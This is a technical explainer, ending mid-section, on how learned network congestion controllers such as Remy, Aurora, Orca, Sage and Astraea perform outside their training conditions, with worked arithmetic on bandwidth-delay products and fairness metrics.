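# How learned network congestion control fails outside its training conditions

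## What congestion control does and how it came to be learned

Congestion control is the rule a computer uses to set how fast it sends data over a network. The computer splits the data into packets, which travel through a chain of links and routers to a receiver. One connection's stream of packets is a flow, and the link whose capacity limits the flows crossing it is their bottleneck. Several flows usually share the bottleneck, and on most paths the senders get no report of its capacity, how many flows share it, or when one of them has stopped. Each sender has only the acknowledgements from its own receiver, the time they took to arrive, and the gaps where packets went missing.

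From the 1980s, engineers wrote these rules by hand. Since about 2018, researchers have also trained neural networks to set the rate, using a limited set of imitated networks. The internet is more varied than any such set, so link speeds, delays and competing traffic can all differ from those in training. How a trained controller fails outside its training conditions depends on simple arithmetic about network paths.

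### What fits on a path

The round-trip time (RTT) is the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement. The base RTT is the RTT when no queue has formed on the path. The bandwidth-delay product (BDP) is the bottleneck bandwidth multiplied by the base RTT, which gives the amount of data that fills the path without queueing. For a 100 Mbps bottleneck and a base RTT of 40 ms, the BDP is 4 million bits, or 500 kB, which is about 333 packets of 1,500 bytes.

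Suppose the sender keeps 200 packets in flight, meaning sent but not yet acknowledged. All 200 get through every 40 ms, which comes to 60 Mbps and leaves 40 Mbps of the link unused. The RTT stays at its minimum and no packets are lost, so the sender's measurements show no problem, and it can discover the unused capacity only by sending more.

If the sender keeps 500 packets in flight, the link still delivers only 100 Mbps, so 167 packets wait in the buffer, the queue at the bottleneck that holds packets arriving faster than they can leave. Each packet takes 0.12 ms to go out, so an arriving packet waits 20 ms. The RTT rises to 60 ms, but throughput is no higher than with 333 packets in flight. If the buffer holds one BDP, it fills when about 667 packets are in flight and the RTT has reached 80 ms. The router then drops the next packet to arrive.

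Buffer size affects how far the RTT rises before packets are dropped. With a buffer of 0.2 BDP, drops begin at 400 packets in flight, when the RTT has risen only to 48 ms, so a sender that monitors delay has had little warning. With a buffer of 4 BDP, the RTT can reach 200 ms before the first drop. Most controllers limit the packets in flight through a number called the congestion window. Some set a sending rate directly, and many do both.

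Each of these signals can have more than one cause. If RTT rises from 40 to 60 ms, a queue may have formed, in which case the sender should slow down. But the route may instead have changed and made the path 20 ms longer, in which case the BDP has grown to 750 kB and the sender should put more data in flight. A missing packet may mean a full buffer or a burst of radio noise (non-congestive loss). A queue may also be caused by another sender's flow. The base RTT and the capacity, the two quantities a sender most needs, are hard to measure together because the base RTT is visible only when the queue is empty and the capacity only when the path is full.

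### Cubic, BBR and Vivace

The oldest rules treat every packet loss as a sign of congestion. Reno, the classic example, adds one packet to its window per round trip and halves the window when a packet is lost. This pattern, called additive increase, multiplicative decrease (AIMD), moves competing flows toward equal rates without anyone assigning them fair shares. If two flows run at 80 and 20 Mbps and both halve their rates, they drop to 40 and 10 Mbps, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 to 30. The equal increases that follow don't change the gap, and the next loss halves it again.

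Cubic is Reno's successor and the default in the Linux, Windows and Apple systems, according to its standard, which Xu, Ha and colleagues (2023), in *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*, set out. When a packet goes missing, Cubic stores the current window as $W_{max}$ and cuts the window to 0.7 of it. Then it grows the window along a cubic curve,

$$W(t) = C(t-K)^3 + W_{max},$$

where $t$ is the time since growth resumed and $K$ the time the curve needs to get back to $W_{max}$. In the example above, a loss at 667 packets takes the window to 467. With the usual value of 0.4 for $C$, the climb back lasts about eight seconds, quick at first and nearly flat as it approaches 667. If no loss comes there, growth speeds up again in search of a new ceiling. Since 467 is more than the 333 packets that fill the path, the link never goes idle, but the queue never empties either. On a noisy link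 the same rule costs a great deal of speed, because Cubic backs off for losses that have nothing to do with congestion.

BBR, developed at Google, bases its sending on estimates of the path's bandwidth and RTT. Its current specification, *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026), describes version 3. A BBR sender multiplies the highest delivery rate it has recently measured by the lowest RTT of the last ten seconds to estimate the BDP. It paces its packets close to the estimated rate and occasionally speeds up to test for new capacity. Every few seconds, it cuts its data in flight to about half the estimated BDP for at least 200 ms, so that the queue can drain and the sender can measure the base RTT. Isolated losses have little effect on BBR, which tolerates up to 2 per cent loss in a round trip when probing for bandwidth. If a route change raises the base RTT from 40 to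 60 ms, the old 40 ms reading expires once it is ten seconds old, and the estimate corrects itself.

A third approach does without a model of the path. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *PCC Vivace*, let the sender experiment. It divides time into monitor intervals of one RTT, sends 5 per cent above its current rate in one interval and 5 per cent below in another, and scores each trial with a utility function:

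$$u = x^{0.9} - 900\,x\,\frac{d(RTT)}{dT} - 11.35\,x\,L$$

Here $x$ is the rate in Mbps, the middle term penalises a growing RTT, and $L$ is the loss rate. At 50 Mbps on an otherwise empty 100 Mbps link, the trials at 52.5 and 47.5 Mbps cause no queue and score 35.3 and 32.3. The slope between them is about 0.6, so the sender raises its rate by about 0.6 Mbps and then repeats the trials. It takes larger steps after several consecutive moves in the same direction. A trial at 105 Mbps exceeds the link's capacity, so the RTT grows by 50 ms every second and the penalty of 4,725 far exceeds the throughput term of 66.

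Vivace learns by adjusting to results, but nobody trains it beforehand, so it has no training conditions. It still has built-in assumptions. For example, Dong and colleagues chose the factor 900 so that, in theory, up to 1,000 senders could share a 1,000 Mbps link without adding delay. The method's main drawback is the time it takes, since every decision needs trials and every trial needs a round trip.

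### Training a controller

Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023) argue for training controllers in *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, the paper that introduced their controller Sage. They argue that for four decades people have studied the existing rules, found where each fails and written another, which then fails somewhere else. An earlier project, Remy, had a computer search for the best rule over a range of networks specified in advance. Later designs mostly use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical score.

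Tian, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury*, give the standard formulation. Time runs in short intervals. At interval $t$ the controller takes in a state $s_t$, which is a list of measurements such as throughput, delay and loss. It returns an action $a_t$, a change to the window or rate. The network responds, a new state follows, and the training software computes a reward $r_t$, a number that is high when the flow is fast and the queue short. The mapping from states to actions is the policy. In a learned controller the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to maximise the expected sum of rewards over the life of a flow,

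$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less.

On the example path, a state might be 60 Mbps, 40 ms and no loss. Enlarging the window by 5 per cent raises the rate to 63 Mbps at the same delay, so the reward goes up and training makes that action more likely in similar states. With 350 packets in flight, the same action only lengthens the queue, so training makes it less likely there. After enough episodes, the policy has learned which actions to take in the states that came up in training. It will also return an action for a state that never came up, because a neural network produces an output for any list of numbers, but nothing in the method ensures that the action is sensible.

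Yen and colleagues distinguish two ways of getting the experience a policy learns from. In online reinforcement learning, the policy controls traffic while it trains, and its own actions generate the data. "Online" means that the policy interacts with a real or imitated network during training, not that training continues after release. In offline reinforcement learning, researchers collect the data once, from any controllers, and then train the policy on it without a network.

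The designs below keep their weights fixed after training. This is their biggest difference from Vivace, which recomputes its utility in every monitor interval and adjusts its sending rate accordingly. A trained policy uses its reward only during training. Once deployed, it applies the same mapping from observations to actions, even when the results would have earned a low reward.

### Orca, Sage and Astraea

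Orca, from 2020, adds a neural network on top of Cubic. The neural network makes a coarse update to the congestion window once per monitoring interval, and between updates Cubic adjusts the same window with every acknowledgement (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025, *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*). Orca's reward includes power, a measure that rises with throughput and falls with delay. Orca also divides its throughput inputs by the highest throughput measured so far on the flow, and its delay inputs by the lowest delay, so that fast and slow links give similar values.

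The design is meant to combine the neural network's performance with Cubic's AIMD-like tendency towards equal shares, but it may not provide both. Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* that the neural network can suppress Cubic's reaction to a loss, which the tendency towards equal shares depends on. In their paper on Jury (a design that keeps bandwidth readings out of the neural network's inputs), Tian and colleagues also worry that Cubic disturbs the neural network's control by changing the rate according to its own internal state.

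Sage learns offline, from recordings of existing controllers. Yen and colleagues ran controllers from the Linux kernel, including Cubic and Vegas, through many emulated networks, where software imitates a link and real packets cross it. They recorded the state, action and reward at each step. In one set of recordings, a single flow runs on a network whose conditions change. In the other, the recorded controller shares a link with Cubic, and the reward is for sharing fairly. The inputs are plain statistics of delay, throughput and loss (averages, minima and maxima), because Yen and colleagues wanted to avoid signals engineered around one particular strategy.

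Sage learns from recordings of other controllers through offline reinforcement learning. Yen and colleagues chose this over imitation because a copy cannot be expected to beat the original. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the stretches where a controller performed poorly, as evidence about which actions lead to low reward, and the resulting policy can combine one controller's response in one state with another's elsewhere. Training sends no packets, so it can run on ordinary rented machines, but the effects of actions have to be estimated from the recordings instead of being tested and measured.

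Usually, a single flow trains alone, and its reward has no term for other flows. To address this, Astraea trains two to five flows together on one emulated link, all running the same policy, with randomised start times and durations. Liao and colleagues made the reward a weighted sum of total throughput minus penalties for delay, loss, unequal throughput across flows, and unsteady throughput within each flow.

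A second neural network, the critic, is used only during training, to estimate future reward. It receives information no real sender could have, including the link's true capacity, delay and buffer size and figures from all the flows. The policy receives only what its own sender can measure. It outputs a number $a$ between −1 and 1. When $a$ is positive, the window is multiplied by $1+\alpha a$, and when $a$ is negative, the window is divided by $1-\alpha a$. The constant $\alpha$ limits the size of each step. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, an output of 0.5 would increase a window of 200 packets to 210.

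Like Orca, Astraea uses mostly ratios as inputs, including current throughput divided by the highest in the flow's history and current delay divided by the lowest. It also uses the highest throughput and the lowest delay without rescaling them, because Liao and colleagues wanted the policy to behave differently on different kinds of path, for instance more cautiously where a long RTT delays the response to any action. Astraea takes the lowest delay from the flow's whole history, whereas BBR takes it from the last ten seconds.

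### How evenly, and over what range

A flow's throughput is the rate at which all its data crosses the link, and its goodput is the part of that rate made up of useful data that reaches the receiver. If a flow has a throughput of 100 Mbps and 5 per cent of its packets repeat earlier ones, its goodput is about 95 Mbps. An aggressive controller sending into a shallow buffer can therefore have high throughput but mediocre goodput.

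Fairness is how evenly flows share a bottleneck. Mazilu and colleagues measure it by the ratio of two flows' goodputs, which is 1 for equal shares. Many other papers use Jain's index. For two flows with goodputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ it is

$$\frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{2\,(x_1^2+x_2^2)}.$$

If two flows get 60 and 40 Mbps on a full 100 Mbps link, the index is 10,000 divided by 10,400, or 0.962. That is less than 0.04 below the maximum of 1, even though one flow gets 50% more than the other.

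| Shares of a 100 Mbps link | Goodput ratio (smaller over larger) | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 60 and 40 | 0.67 | 0.962 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.25 | 0.735 |
| 100 and 0 | 0.00 | 0.500 |

Liao and colleagues left Jain's index out of Astraea's reward because it barely changes when throughputs are nearly equal, which gives training little to work with. The index falls with the square of the relative spread. They instead used the standard deviation of the flows' throughputs divided by the total, which grows in proportion to the gap. Jain's index can also make test results look fairer than they are. A score of 0.95 describes a noticeably uneven split, and two flows score 0.5 even when one gets no throughput at all.

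When one of the flows runs Cubic, researchers also consider friendliness. Mazilu and colleagues count a controller as friendly if it takes no more bandwidth than the Cubic flow. By that standard, a controller that gives up nearly the whole link is friendly, even though the split is very unfair.

The last term is the training range, the span of link speeds, delays, buffers, loss rates and competing flows on which a policy was trained. For Astraea, Liao and colleagues list 40 to 160 Mbps, base RTTs of 10 to 140 ms, buffer factors from 0.1 to 16, and two to five flows. The BDP therefore runs from about 33 to 1,870 packets. Mazilu and colleagues and the Jury paper both put the upper speed at 100 Mbps, so a test of Astraea at 120 Mbps is within the range only by Liao and colleagues' account. Ranges also differ between studies. *PolicyCache* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several learned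 controllers and gives their training range as 0 to 100 Mbps, 0 to 30 ms of one-way delay, and up to 0.8 per cent random loss.

Widening the training range to cover the internet is hard. Both the Jury and PolicyCache papers point to equipment along real paths, such as traffic shapers that hold a flow to a set rate, whose behaviour would take a lot of resources to reproduce in training. A range given as minima and maxima also doesn't describe how conditions change over time. Mazilu and colleagues note that the training of Orca, Sage and Astraea included no changes in base RTT during a connection. Astraea's training therefore didn't include a 100 Mbps path whose base RTT jumps from 40 to 80 ms halfway through a download, even though such a path stays within every limit listed for Astraea.

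## The designers' own tests beyond the training range

The designers of a learned controller are usually the first to test it outside its training range. They choose the test conditions and have a design to promote, so their results are probably biased in its favor. But they also have exact records of what the training covered, which outsiders often have to reconstruct. The earliest such tests were of Remy, which uses no neural network.

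### Remy

In 2013, Winstein and Balakrishnan, in *TCP ex Machina*, described how Remy computes a congestion control rule from written assumptions. The designer supplies a range of networks (link speeds, base RTTs and numbers of senders), a pattern for when senders start and stop, and an objective, usually

$$U = \log(\text{throughput}) - \delta \log(\text{delay}),$$

where $\delta$ sets how much delay matters. Remy then searches for the rule with the highest total across all senders in simulation, where software imitates the packets as well as the link. Once the search ends, the rule never changes.

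The rule is a table that maps three measurements to an action. The measurements are the average gap between arriving acknowledgements, the average gap between the sending times of the acknowledged packets, and the latest RTT divided by the lowest RTT on the connection. The sender updates them with every acknowledgement and looks up the matching action, which multiplies the window by one number, adds another number to it and sets a minimum gap between packets.

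The search starts with a single entry that applies the same action everywhere. Remy simulates the rule on at least 16 networks from the designer's range, finds the entry that the senders use most, tries about 100 changes to its action and keeps the best. Every few rounds, it splits the most-used entry into eight smaller ones. The general-purpose rules ended up with 162 to 204 entries, with the finest divisions around the measurements that came up most often in simulation. Measurements that never came up still fall under some entry, but the search either tuned that entry's action for other measurements or never tuned it.

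Winstein and Balakrishnan computed these rules for links of 10 to 20 Mbps, base RTTs of 100 to 200 ms and up to 16 senders. On a 15 Mbps link with eight senders, well within that range, one rule had 1.7 times Cubic's median throughput and less than a third of its queueing delay. They then replayed recordings from mobile networks, where the speed varied between 0 and 50 Mbps, and set the base RTT to 50 ms. With four senders on the Verizon recording, the same rule still beat Cubic, but with only 1.2 times its throughput and about 59% of its delay.

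Another experiment varied only the link speed. Winstein and Balakrishnan computed one rule for exactly 15 Mbps and another for 4.7 to 47 Mbps. The specialised rule scored best at 15 Mbps, but its score fell quickly at higher or lower speeds. The wider rule beat Cubic assisted by queue management in the router over almost all of its range, but its performance also deteriorated outside that range.

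A likely explanation is that two of the three measurements Remy uses as inputs are absolute times. Packets of 1,500 bytes leave a 15 Mbps bottleneck 0.8 ms apart and a 150 Mbps bottleneck 0.08 ms apart, so the sender uses a different part of its table on a faster link. Table entries also set the minimum gap between sent packets as an absolute time, so an entry with a gap of 0.8 ms limits the sender to 15 Mbps on any link. RTT is an input only as a ratio, because Winstein and Balakrishnan didn't want the rule to behave differently for different RTTs.

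The designers had no way to predict how a rule would respond to unexpected inputs without exhaustive testing, and they left open whether it might fail catastrophically. In a mailing-list message with the same title as the paper, *TCP ex Machina*, Winstein (2013) replied to a reader who doubted that the method could produce a rule for arbitrary networks. Winstein shared the doubt but pointed out that no existing controller works everywhere either. Those that react to loss, for example, do badly with large buffers or random loss. Tests of a learned controller outside its training range should therefore compare it with rule-based controllers under the same conditions.

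### Which wrong assumptions are costly

A year later, in *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control*, Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues used Remy to measure how much performance is lost by designing for the wrong network. They computed rules for one set of networks and ran them on another. They compared the results with an ideal controller that is given every link speed and every sender's start and stop times, and that gives each flow its fair share with no queue.

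Between 22 and 44 Mbps, a rule designed for link speeds of 1 to 1,000 Mbps came within 3 per cent of the throughput of a rule designed for only that narrower range, but had 46 per cent higher queueing delay. The rules designed for narrower ranges again performed worse outside those ranges.

The number of senders mattered much more. On a 15 Mbps link with a base RTT of 150 ms, Sivaraman and colleagues tested a rule trained for one or two senders with as many as 100 at once. With an unlimited buffer, long queues formed. With a buffer of 5 BDP, the link dropped so many packets that retransmissions outnumbered first transmissions. The BDP of this path is about 188 packets. If two senders each add five packets to their windows, the path can easily absorb the extra 10, but 100 senders doing the same add 500. A rule trained for 1 to 100 senders avoided these problems, but it was too cautious with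 few senders and left capacity unused. Training for more senders therefore has a drawback that training for more link speeds does not.

The results for RTT were odder. A rule computed for exactly 150 ms performed well between 50 and 250 ms but very badly below 50 ms. When Sivaraman and colleagues let the RTT vary from 145 to 155 ms during the search, the new rule performed well from 1 to 300 ms, about as well as a rule computed for 50 to 250 ms. They did not try to find out why, since the rules' internal logic was outside the study's aims. Perhaps a search with a single RTT can exploit coincidences of timing that even slight variation removes. The limits of a training range are a poor guide to where a rule will fail, because two nearly identical ranges produced very different rules.

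Sivaraman and colleagues also tested competition with older controllers. They computed one rule assuming that all senders use it, and another assuming that a Reno-style flow is present half the time. On a 10 Mbps link shared with Reno-style traffic, the first rule got less than its fair share, while the second got its full share, with 36 per cent more throughput and 37 per cent less queueing delay than the first. But when all senders on the link used the same rule, the second rule's queueing delay was more than twice the first's.

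A wrong assumption about the path's layout reduced performance less. On a path with two bottlenecks, a rule computed for one bottleneck achieved 17 per cent less throughput than a rule computed for the actual layout, but still about seven times as much as Cubic. All these experiments were simulations, though Sivaraman and colleagues designed the rules in one simulator and tested them in another so that the results would not depend on one simulator's quirks. They cautioned that the findings might apply only to Remy and similar methods.

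### Replacing Remy's table

For their early 2026 Stanford course project, *Generalization in Learned Congestion Control*, Nguyen, Grant and Abraham tried two replacements for Remy's table in its simulator. They kept Remy's actions and the four measurements from the 2014 study, which had added a slower average of the acknowledgement gap. The first replacement was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning at 15 Mbps. The second was program code that a large language model, GPT-5.3-codex, rewrote over 15 generations, and the search kept the versions that improved on their predecessors.

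The tests covered 99 link speeds from 1 to 1,000 Mbps, with two senders, a base RTT of 150 ms and unlimited buffers. The score was

$$S = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{throughput}}{\text{capacity}}\right) - \log_2\left(\frac{\text{delay}}{\text{base RTT}}\right).$$

A score of 0 means a full link and no queue, and halving the throughput or doubling the delay costs one point.

At 15 Mbps, the Remy table for that speed scored best, with the neural network slightly behind, but the neural network did slightly better at nearby speeds. The evolved code was worse than both at 15 Mbps, much better on faster links and erratic on slower ones. One evolved program scored between −0.22 and −0.48 from 39 to 1,000 Mbps, while Remy's score fell to −1.88, equivalent to using 27 per cent of the link with no queue. No method was best both inside and outside the training conditions, and how well a method did outside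 them depended on whether the link was faster or slower than in training.

It may have handled fast links well because its code estimates the BDP from measurements. Nguyen and colleagues examined the final programs from eight runs and found that all of them divided the lowest RTT by the average gap between acknowledgements. If one flow fills a 15 Mbps link, this gives 150 ms divided by 0.8 ms, or about 188 packets. At 150 Mbps, it gives 1,875. The formula adjusts to speeds absent from training, whereas a table needs suitable entries for them.

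This doesn't show that evolution alone can produce general rules. BBR also relies on an estimate of the BDP, and Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether the search led to the formula or the language model reproduced familiar designs. The code also failed to improve when the language model received scores from 15 Mbps alone. It began to improve only with separate scores from six link speeds, which is more information than a rule for a single speed gets. Nguyen and colleagues trained only one table and one neural network for each condition and had limited computing time for Remy, so the small differences at 15 Mbps may be due to chance, though the gap on fast links is much larger.

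### Aurora's design

Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, kept absolute measurements out of their controller altogether. The controller, Aurora, sets a sending rate for one monitor interval at a time, as Vivace does. Each interval yields three numbers:

- The latency gradient is the rate at which latency is changing.
- The latency ratio is the interval's mean latency divided by the lowest mean latency of any interval on the connection.
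- The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged.

The state is a list of these numbers for the last $k$ intervals. Jay and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 1 to 10. Two intervals eventually did about as well as ten, but one interval did not achieve comparable results in the training time available. With a history, the policy can respond to how the measurements changed after its own actions.

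The neural network is small, with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. Its output $a_t$ changes the sending rate from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_{t-1}(1+\alpha a_t)$ if $a_t$ is positive and to $x_{t-1}/(1-\alpha a_t)$ if it is negative, with $\alpha = 0.025$. An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5 per cent, and an output of −1 exactly undoes that increase. Astraea later used the same formula for its window.

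If the output stays at 1, the rate takes $\ln 20/\ln 1.025$, or about 121 intervals, to grow twentyfold. In training, flows started at 30 to 150 per cent of the link's speed, so at this pace the slowest starter needed 49 intervals to fill the link. A flow that starts at 6 Mbps on a 120 Mbps link, with 60 ms intervals, takes about seven seconds to reach full speed. It sends 34 MB in that time, which the full link could carry in 2.3 seconds. Seven seconds barely changes the average over a two-minute test, but most internet flows are short, as Ware, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (2026).

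The reward for training is

$$r = 10 \times \text{throughput} - 1000 \times \text{latency} - 2000 \times \text{loss},$$

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. At 400 packets per second, 100 ms of latency and no loss, the reward is 3,900. Another 100 ms of queueing costs 100 points, as much as losing 5 per cent of the packets or giving up 10 packets per second of throughput.

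Jay and colleagues chose these weights to balance throughput and latency for their training conditions. On a 128 Mbps link, full throughput adds about 107,000 points to the reward, while an extra 100 ms of latency still subtracts only 100. The imbalance doesn't affect the trained policy, but retraining Aurora on fast links with the same reward would give it little incentive to keep queues short.

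### Aurora's tests

Jay and colleagues trained Aurora in a simple simulator, with one sender and a fixed link speed in each episode. They then tested it in emulation, with real packets, on links well outside the training conditions.

| Condition | Training | Tests | Result for Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link speed | 1.2–6 Mbps | 1–128 Mbps | Nearly full use at all speeds, with far less delay than Cubic |
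| Link latency | 50–500 ms | 1–512 ms | Poor at 1 ms |
| Buffer | 2–2,981 packets | 1–10,000 packets | Throughput similar to Vivace's and well above Cubic's |
| Random loss | 0–5% | Up to 8% | Near-capacity throughput at higher loss than Cubic or Vivace could handle |
| Changes in link speed | None | New speed between 16 and 32 Mbps every five seconds | Throughput close to BBR's, with less delay |

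Each test ran for two minutes with a single sender. The link speed was 30 Mbps and the latency 30 ms unless the test varied them. Both values were outside the training range, so the loss and buffer tests combined several conditions absent from training.

The result for link speed is the most impressive, since 128 Mbps is more than 20 times the highest speed in training. The choice of inputs probably explains much of it. If a sender exceeds the capacity of a 5 Mbps link by 10 per cent, latency grows by 0.1 seconds every second while the buffer has room, and the sending ratio is 1.1. A 10 per cent excess on a 100 Mbps link produces the same two values. When either link has spare capacity and no queue, the gradient is 0 and both ratios are 1. The neural network therefore receives largely familiar inputs on a much faster link, and a policy that speeds up until latency starts to rise can work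 at both speeds.

The same choice of inputs helps explain the failure at 1 ms. Dividing by the lowest latency makes long paths look alike, but it also magnifies noise on very short ones. Jay and colleagues blame noise for the failure, because real packet processing in the emulator changed latency by around 1 ms and their simulator had no such noise. An extra 1 ms raises the latency ratio to only 1.02 on a path with 50 ms of latency, but to 2 on a 1 ms path. In training, a ratio of 2 meant that queueing had doubled the latency, which is a good reason to slow down.

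Random loss is harder to separate from congestion. If 8 per cent of packets disappear at random, the sending ratio is about 1.09, about the same as when the sender exceeds the link's capacity by 9 per cent. Rising latency distinguishes congestion from random loss when the buffer is deep, but if the buffer holds only a few packets, latency barely changes in either case and the policy has to rely on its history. As Jay and colleagues explain, random loss stays the same when the sender changes its rate, whereas loss from congestion increases with the rate.

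On the links with changing speeds, Aurora had higher throughput and lower latency than Vivace. Compared with Copa, a rule-based controller that aims for low delay, its throughput was 4.2 per cent higher and its latency 16 per cent higher. The link speeds changed slowly relative to how fast Aurora can adjust its rate. Each speed lasted five seconds, and with an output of −1, Aurora needs 28 intervals to halve its rate, or 1.7 seconds at 60 ms per interval. Jay and colleagues call this a simplified case, and real mobile links can change more erratically.

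Aurora's designers concluded that it was "surprisingly robust" outside its training conditions. Their single-flow results support this in almost every condition they tested, with the 1 ms path as the clear exception. But they noted that Aurora had no performance guarantees outside its training conditions, and suggested that a future version might detect unfamiliar conditions and switch to another controller.

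### What a single flow leaves out

A test with one flow on one link can show whether a controller fills the link, how much delay it adds and whether random loss slows it down unnecessarily, but not how it shares a link with other flows. This is a serious gap for Aurora, because nothing in its inputs indicates whether a flow has more or less than its fair share.

Suppose two Aurora flows run at 80 and 20 Mbps on a 100 Mbps link with no queue. Both have a gradient of 0 and ratios of 1, so the policy gives both the same output. If each speeds up by 2.5 per cent, they reach 82 and 20.5 Mbps and a queue starts to form. Both then measure the same rising latency, and if each reverses its increase, they return to 80 and 20 Mbps. Reno's equal increases would narrow the ratio between the flows, but Aurora multiplies both rates by the same factor, so the faster flow stays four times as fast as the slower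 one. In practice, differences in timing and measurement would disturb this symmetry, but nothing in the design reliably pushes the flows towards equal shares.

A flow's start time can also matter. If a new flow joins a path with a base RTT of 40 ms when the queue already adds 20 ms, the lowest latency it records is 60 ms. Its latency ratio is 1, as if the path were empty, while the older flow's ratio is 1.5. The older flow therefore gets a stronger signal to slow down from the same queue.

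Aurora may also give up capacity when it competes with Cubic, because of the queue that Cubic builds. Remy's rule similarly lost out to Reno-style traffic when it was designed to compete only with copies of itself. Jay and colleagues acknowledged that Aurora might be unfair. They also worried that, if trained against older controllers, it might learn to take capacity from them by causing packet loss to make them back off. Remy's designers had already run tests with several flows and mixed controllers, so Aurora's evaluation was narrower in this respect.

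Jay and colleagues also kept the route fixed within each run of these tests, though they varied the latency between runs. They reasoned that routes change far more slowly than a controller makes decisions. But a controller that decides every 40 ms makes 15,000 decisions in a ten-minute flow, so a route change during the flow is quite possible. If the base RTT jumps from 40 to 80 ms, Aurora's latency ratio stays at 2 for the rest of the connection, even when the queue is empty, because the lowest recorded latency never expires.

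Test results can still mislead when a second flow is added. Ware and colleagues ran three BBR flows against one Cubic flow in two settings and got a Jain's index of 0.8 in both, although Cubic took too much of the link in one and BBR took too much in the other. They also found that some competing flows take a long time to settle, so the result depends on when the test stops. *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, by Duke and Fairhurst, is the current guidance from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. It calls for comprehensive testing to prevent harm to existing flows.

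### PolicyCache's sweeps

Tian and colleagues ran more recent tests for the 2026 paper on PolicyCache, a controller that learns afresh within each flow. These tests also used a single flow, but they covered faster links and more controllers, comparing Aurora, Orca and Astraea with rule-based controllers and Vivace.

The designers changed one condition at a time: link speed from 40 to 600 Mbps (at most 100 in training), one-way delay from 15 to 120 ms (at most 30), and random loss from 0 to 1.5 per cent (at most 0.8). The buffer held one bandwidth-delay product (BDP), which is about 500 packets at the upper limits of the training range. The BDP reaches 1,500 packets at the top of the speed sweep and 2,400 at the top of the delay sweep, so the controllers had to keep far more data in flight than in training.

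Aurora, Orca and Astraea did well inside the training range. Outside it, their performance stayed reasonable along some dimensions and dropped sharply along others. Tian and colleagues measured performance as power, here the share of the link in use divided by the one-way delay. A controller that leaves half the link idle can have the same power as one that fills the link but doubles the delay. In a second set of sweeps, they measured link use and delay separately. Above 300 Mbps, the learned controllers either left capacity unused or built long queues.

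The sweeps do not clearly separate trained from untrained conditions. Tian and colleagues ran the first delay and loss sweeps at 120 Mbps, so every point in them was above the 100 Mbps training limit. For the second set, they used the models that each controller's designers had published. If the published Aurora model was trained as Jay and colleagues describe, it had never run above 6 Mbps, and the entire speed sweep, which began at 10 Mbps, was outside its range. The sweeps are good evidence that performance falls at high speeds and long delays, but weaker evidence that it falls at the edge of the training range.

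Aurora's failures above 300 Mbps don't contradict its original tests, which stopped at 128 Mbps. Tian and colleagues attribute the failures to too little training with large bandwidth-delay products. Aurora's software may also have contributed. In a separate measurement, it used 131 per cent of a processor core, compared with about 1 per cent for Cubic. Such a heavy load could slow a sender on a fast link regardless of its policy.

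Tian and colleagues also tested Astraea on a 100 Mbps connection with a base delay of 1 ms, adding random delay variation in steps from 1 to 20 ms. With large variation, Astraea failed to use the available capacity, which they attribute to misleading RTT measurements. Like Aurora, Astraea divides the current delay by the lowest recorded delay, so this failure resembles Aurora's on the 1 ms path.

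Rule-based controllers also did badly in some tests. Cubic had low power throughout the first sweeps, and random loss reduced it further. Vegas, an older controller that tries to keep only a few packets in the queue, did reasonably well on slow links but left much of the capacity unused on fast ones. The queueing delay it relies on shrinks as links get faster. Three queued packets add 0.9 ms at 40 Mbps but only 0.06 ms at 600 Mbps, which is 0.2 per cent of a 30 ms base RTT, so tiny variations in delay can make Vegas slow down on a nearly empty link. Anyone who knows Vegas's rule can predict this without running a test. Tian and colleagues offer no comparable calculation for the learned controllers, and explain only in general terms that a policy becomes unpredictable or ineffective once conditions leave its training data.

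## Independent tests with competing flows and changing paths

The designers' tests mostly ran one flow over a link with fixed properties. Real links carry several flows at once, and a path can change while a flow is using it. In the largest set of independent tests under these conditions, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis of the University of Sussex compared Orca, Sage and Astraea with Vivace, Cubic and BBRv3, the third version of BBR. They measured 6,270 flows over 404 hours. They used the designers' published trained models and had no controller of their own in the comparison.

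An earlier Sussex study of Aurora and Orca comprised 1,950 flows and 160 hours, including flows that ran Cubic (Giacomoni and Parisis, 2024, *Data for Reinforcement Learning-based Congestion Control*). Both learned controllers quickly took all the available capacity and tolerated random loss, but they caused heavy packet loss in normal operation and shared the link unfairly in almost every setting. Giacomoni, in *Reinforcement Learning-based Congestion Control*, argued that earlier evaluations had under-reported such weaknesses. Those evaluations concentrated on single flows and often left out settings such as the buffer size, without which a throughput figure is hard to interpret.

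### The test network

Both studies used Mininet, which creates a network of virtual computers and links inside one real computer. The virtual computers send real packets through Linux's networking code. In the basic layout, all flows crossed one bottleneck, usually at 100 Mbps, with a buffer of 0.2, 1 or 4 BDP. The later study ran most experiments five times.

In the two-flow tests, the researchers compared goodput only over the last 500 RTTs, which is 40 seconds on an 80 ms path. The flows had time to settle before then, so a low score reflects a lasting imbalance rather than one flow being slow to speed up.

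### Two flows with the same controller

Astraea shared the link most evenly. On a path with a base RTT of 80 ms, the windows of two Astraea flows differed by about 50 packets at every buffer size. The path's BDP is 667 packets, so windows of 358 and 308 packets, for example, would give a goodput ratio of 0.86.

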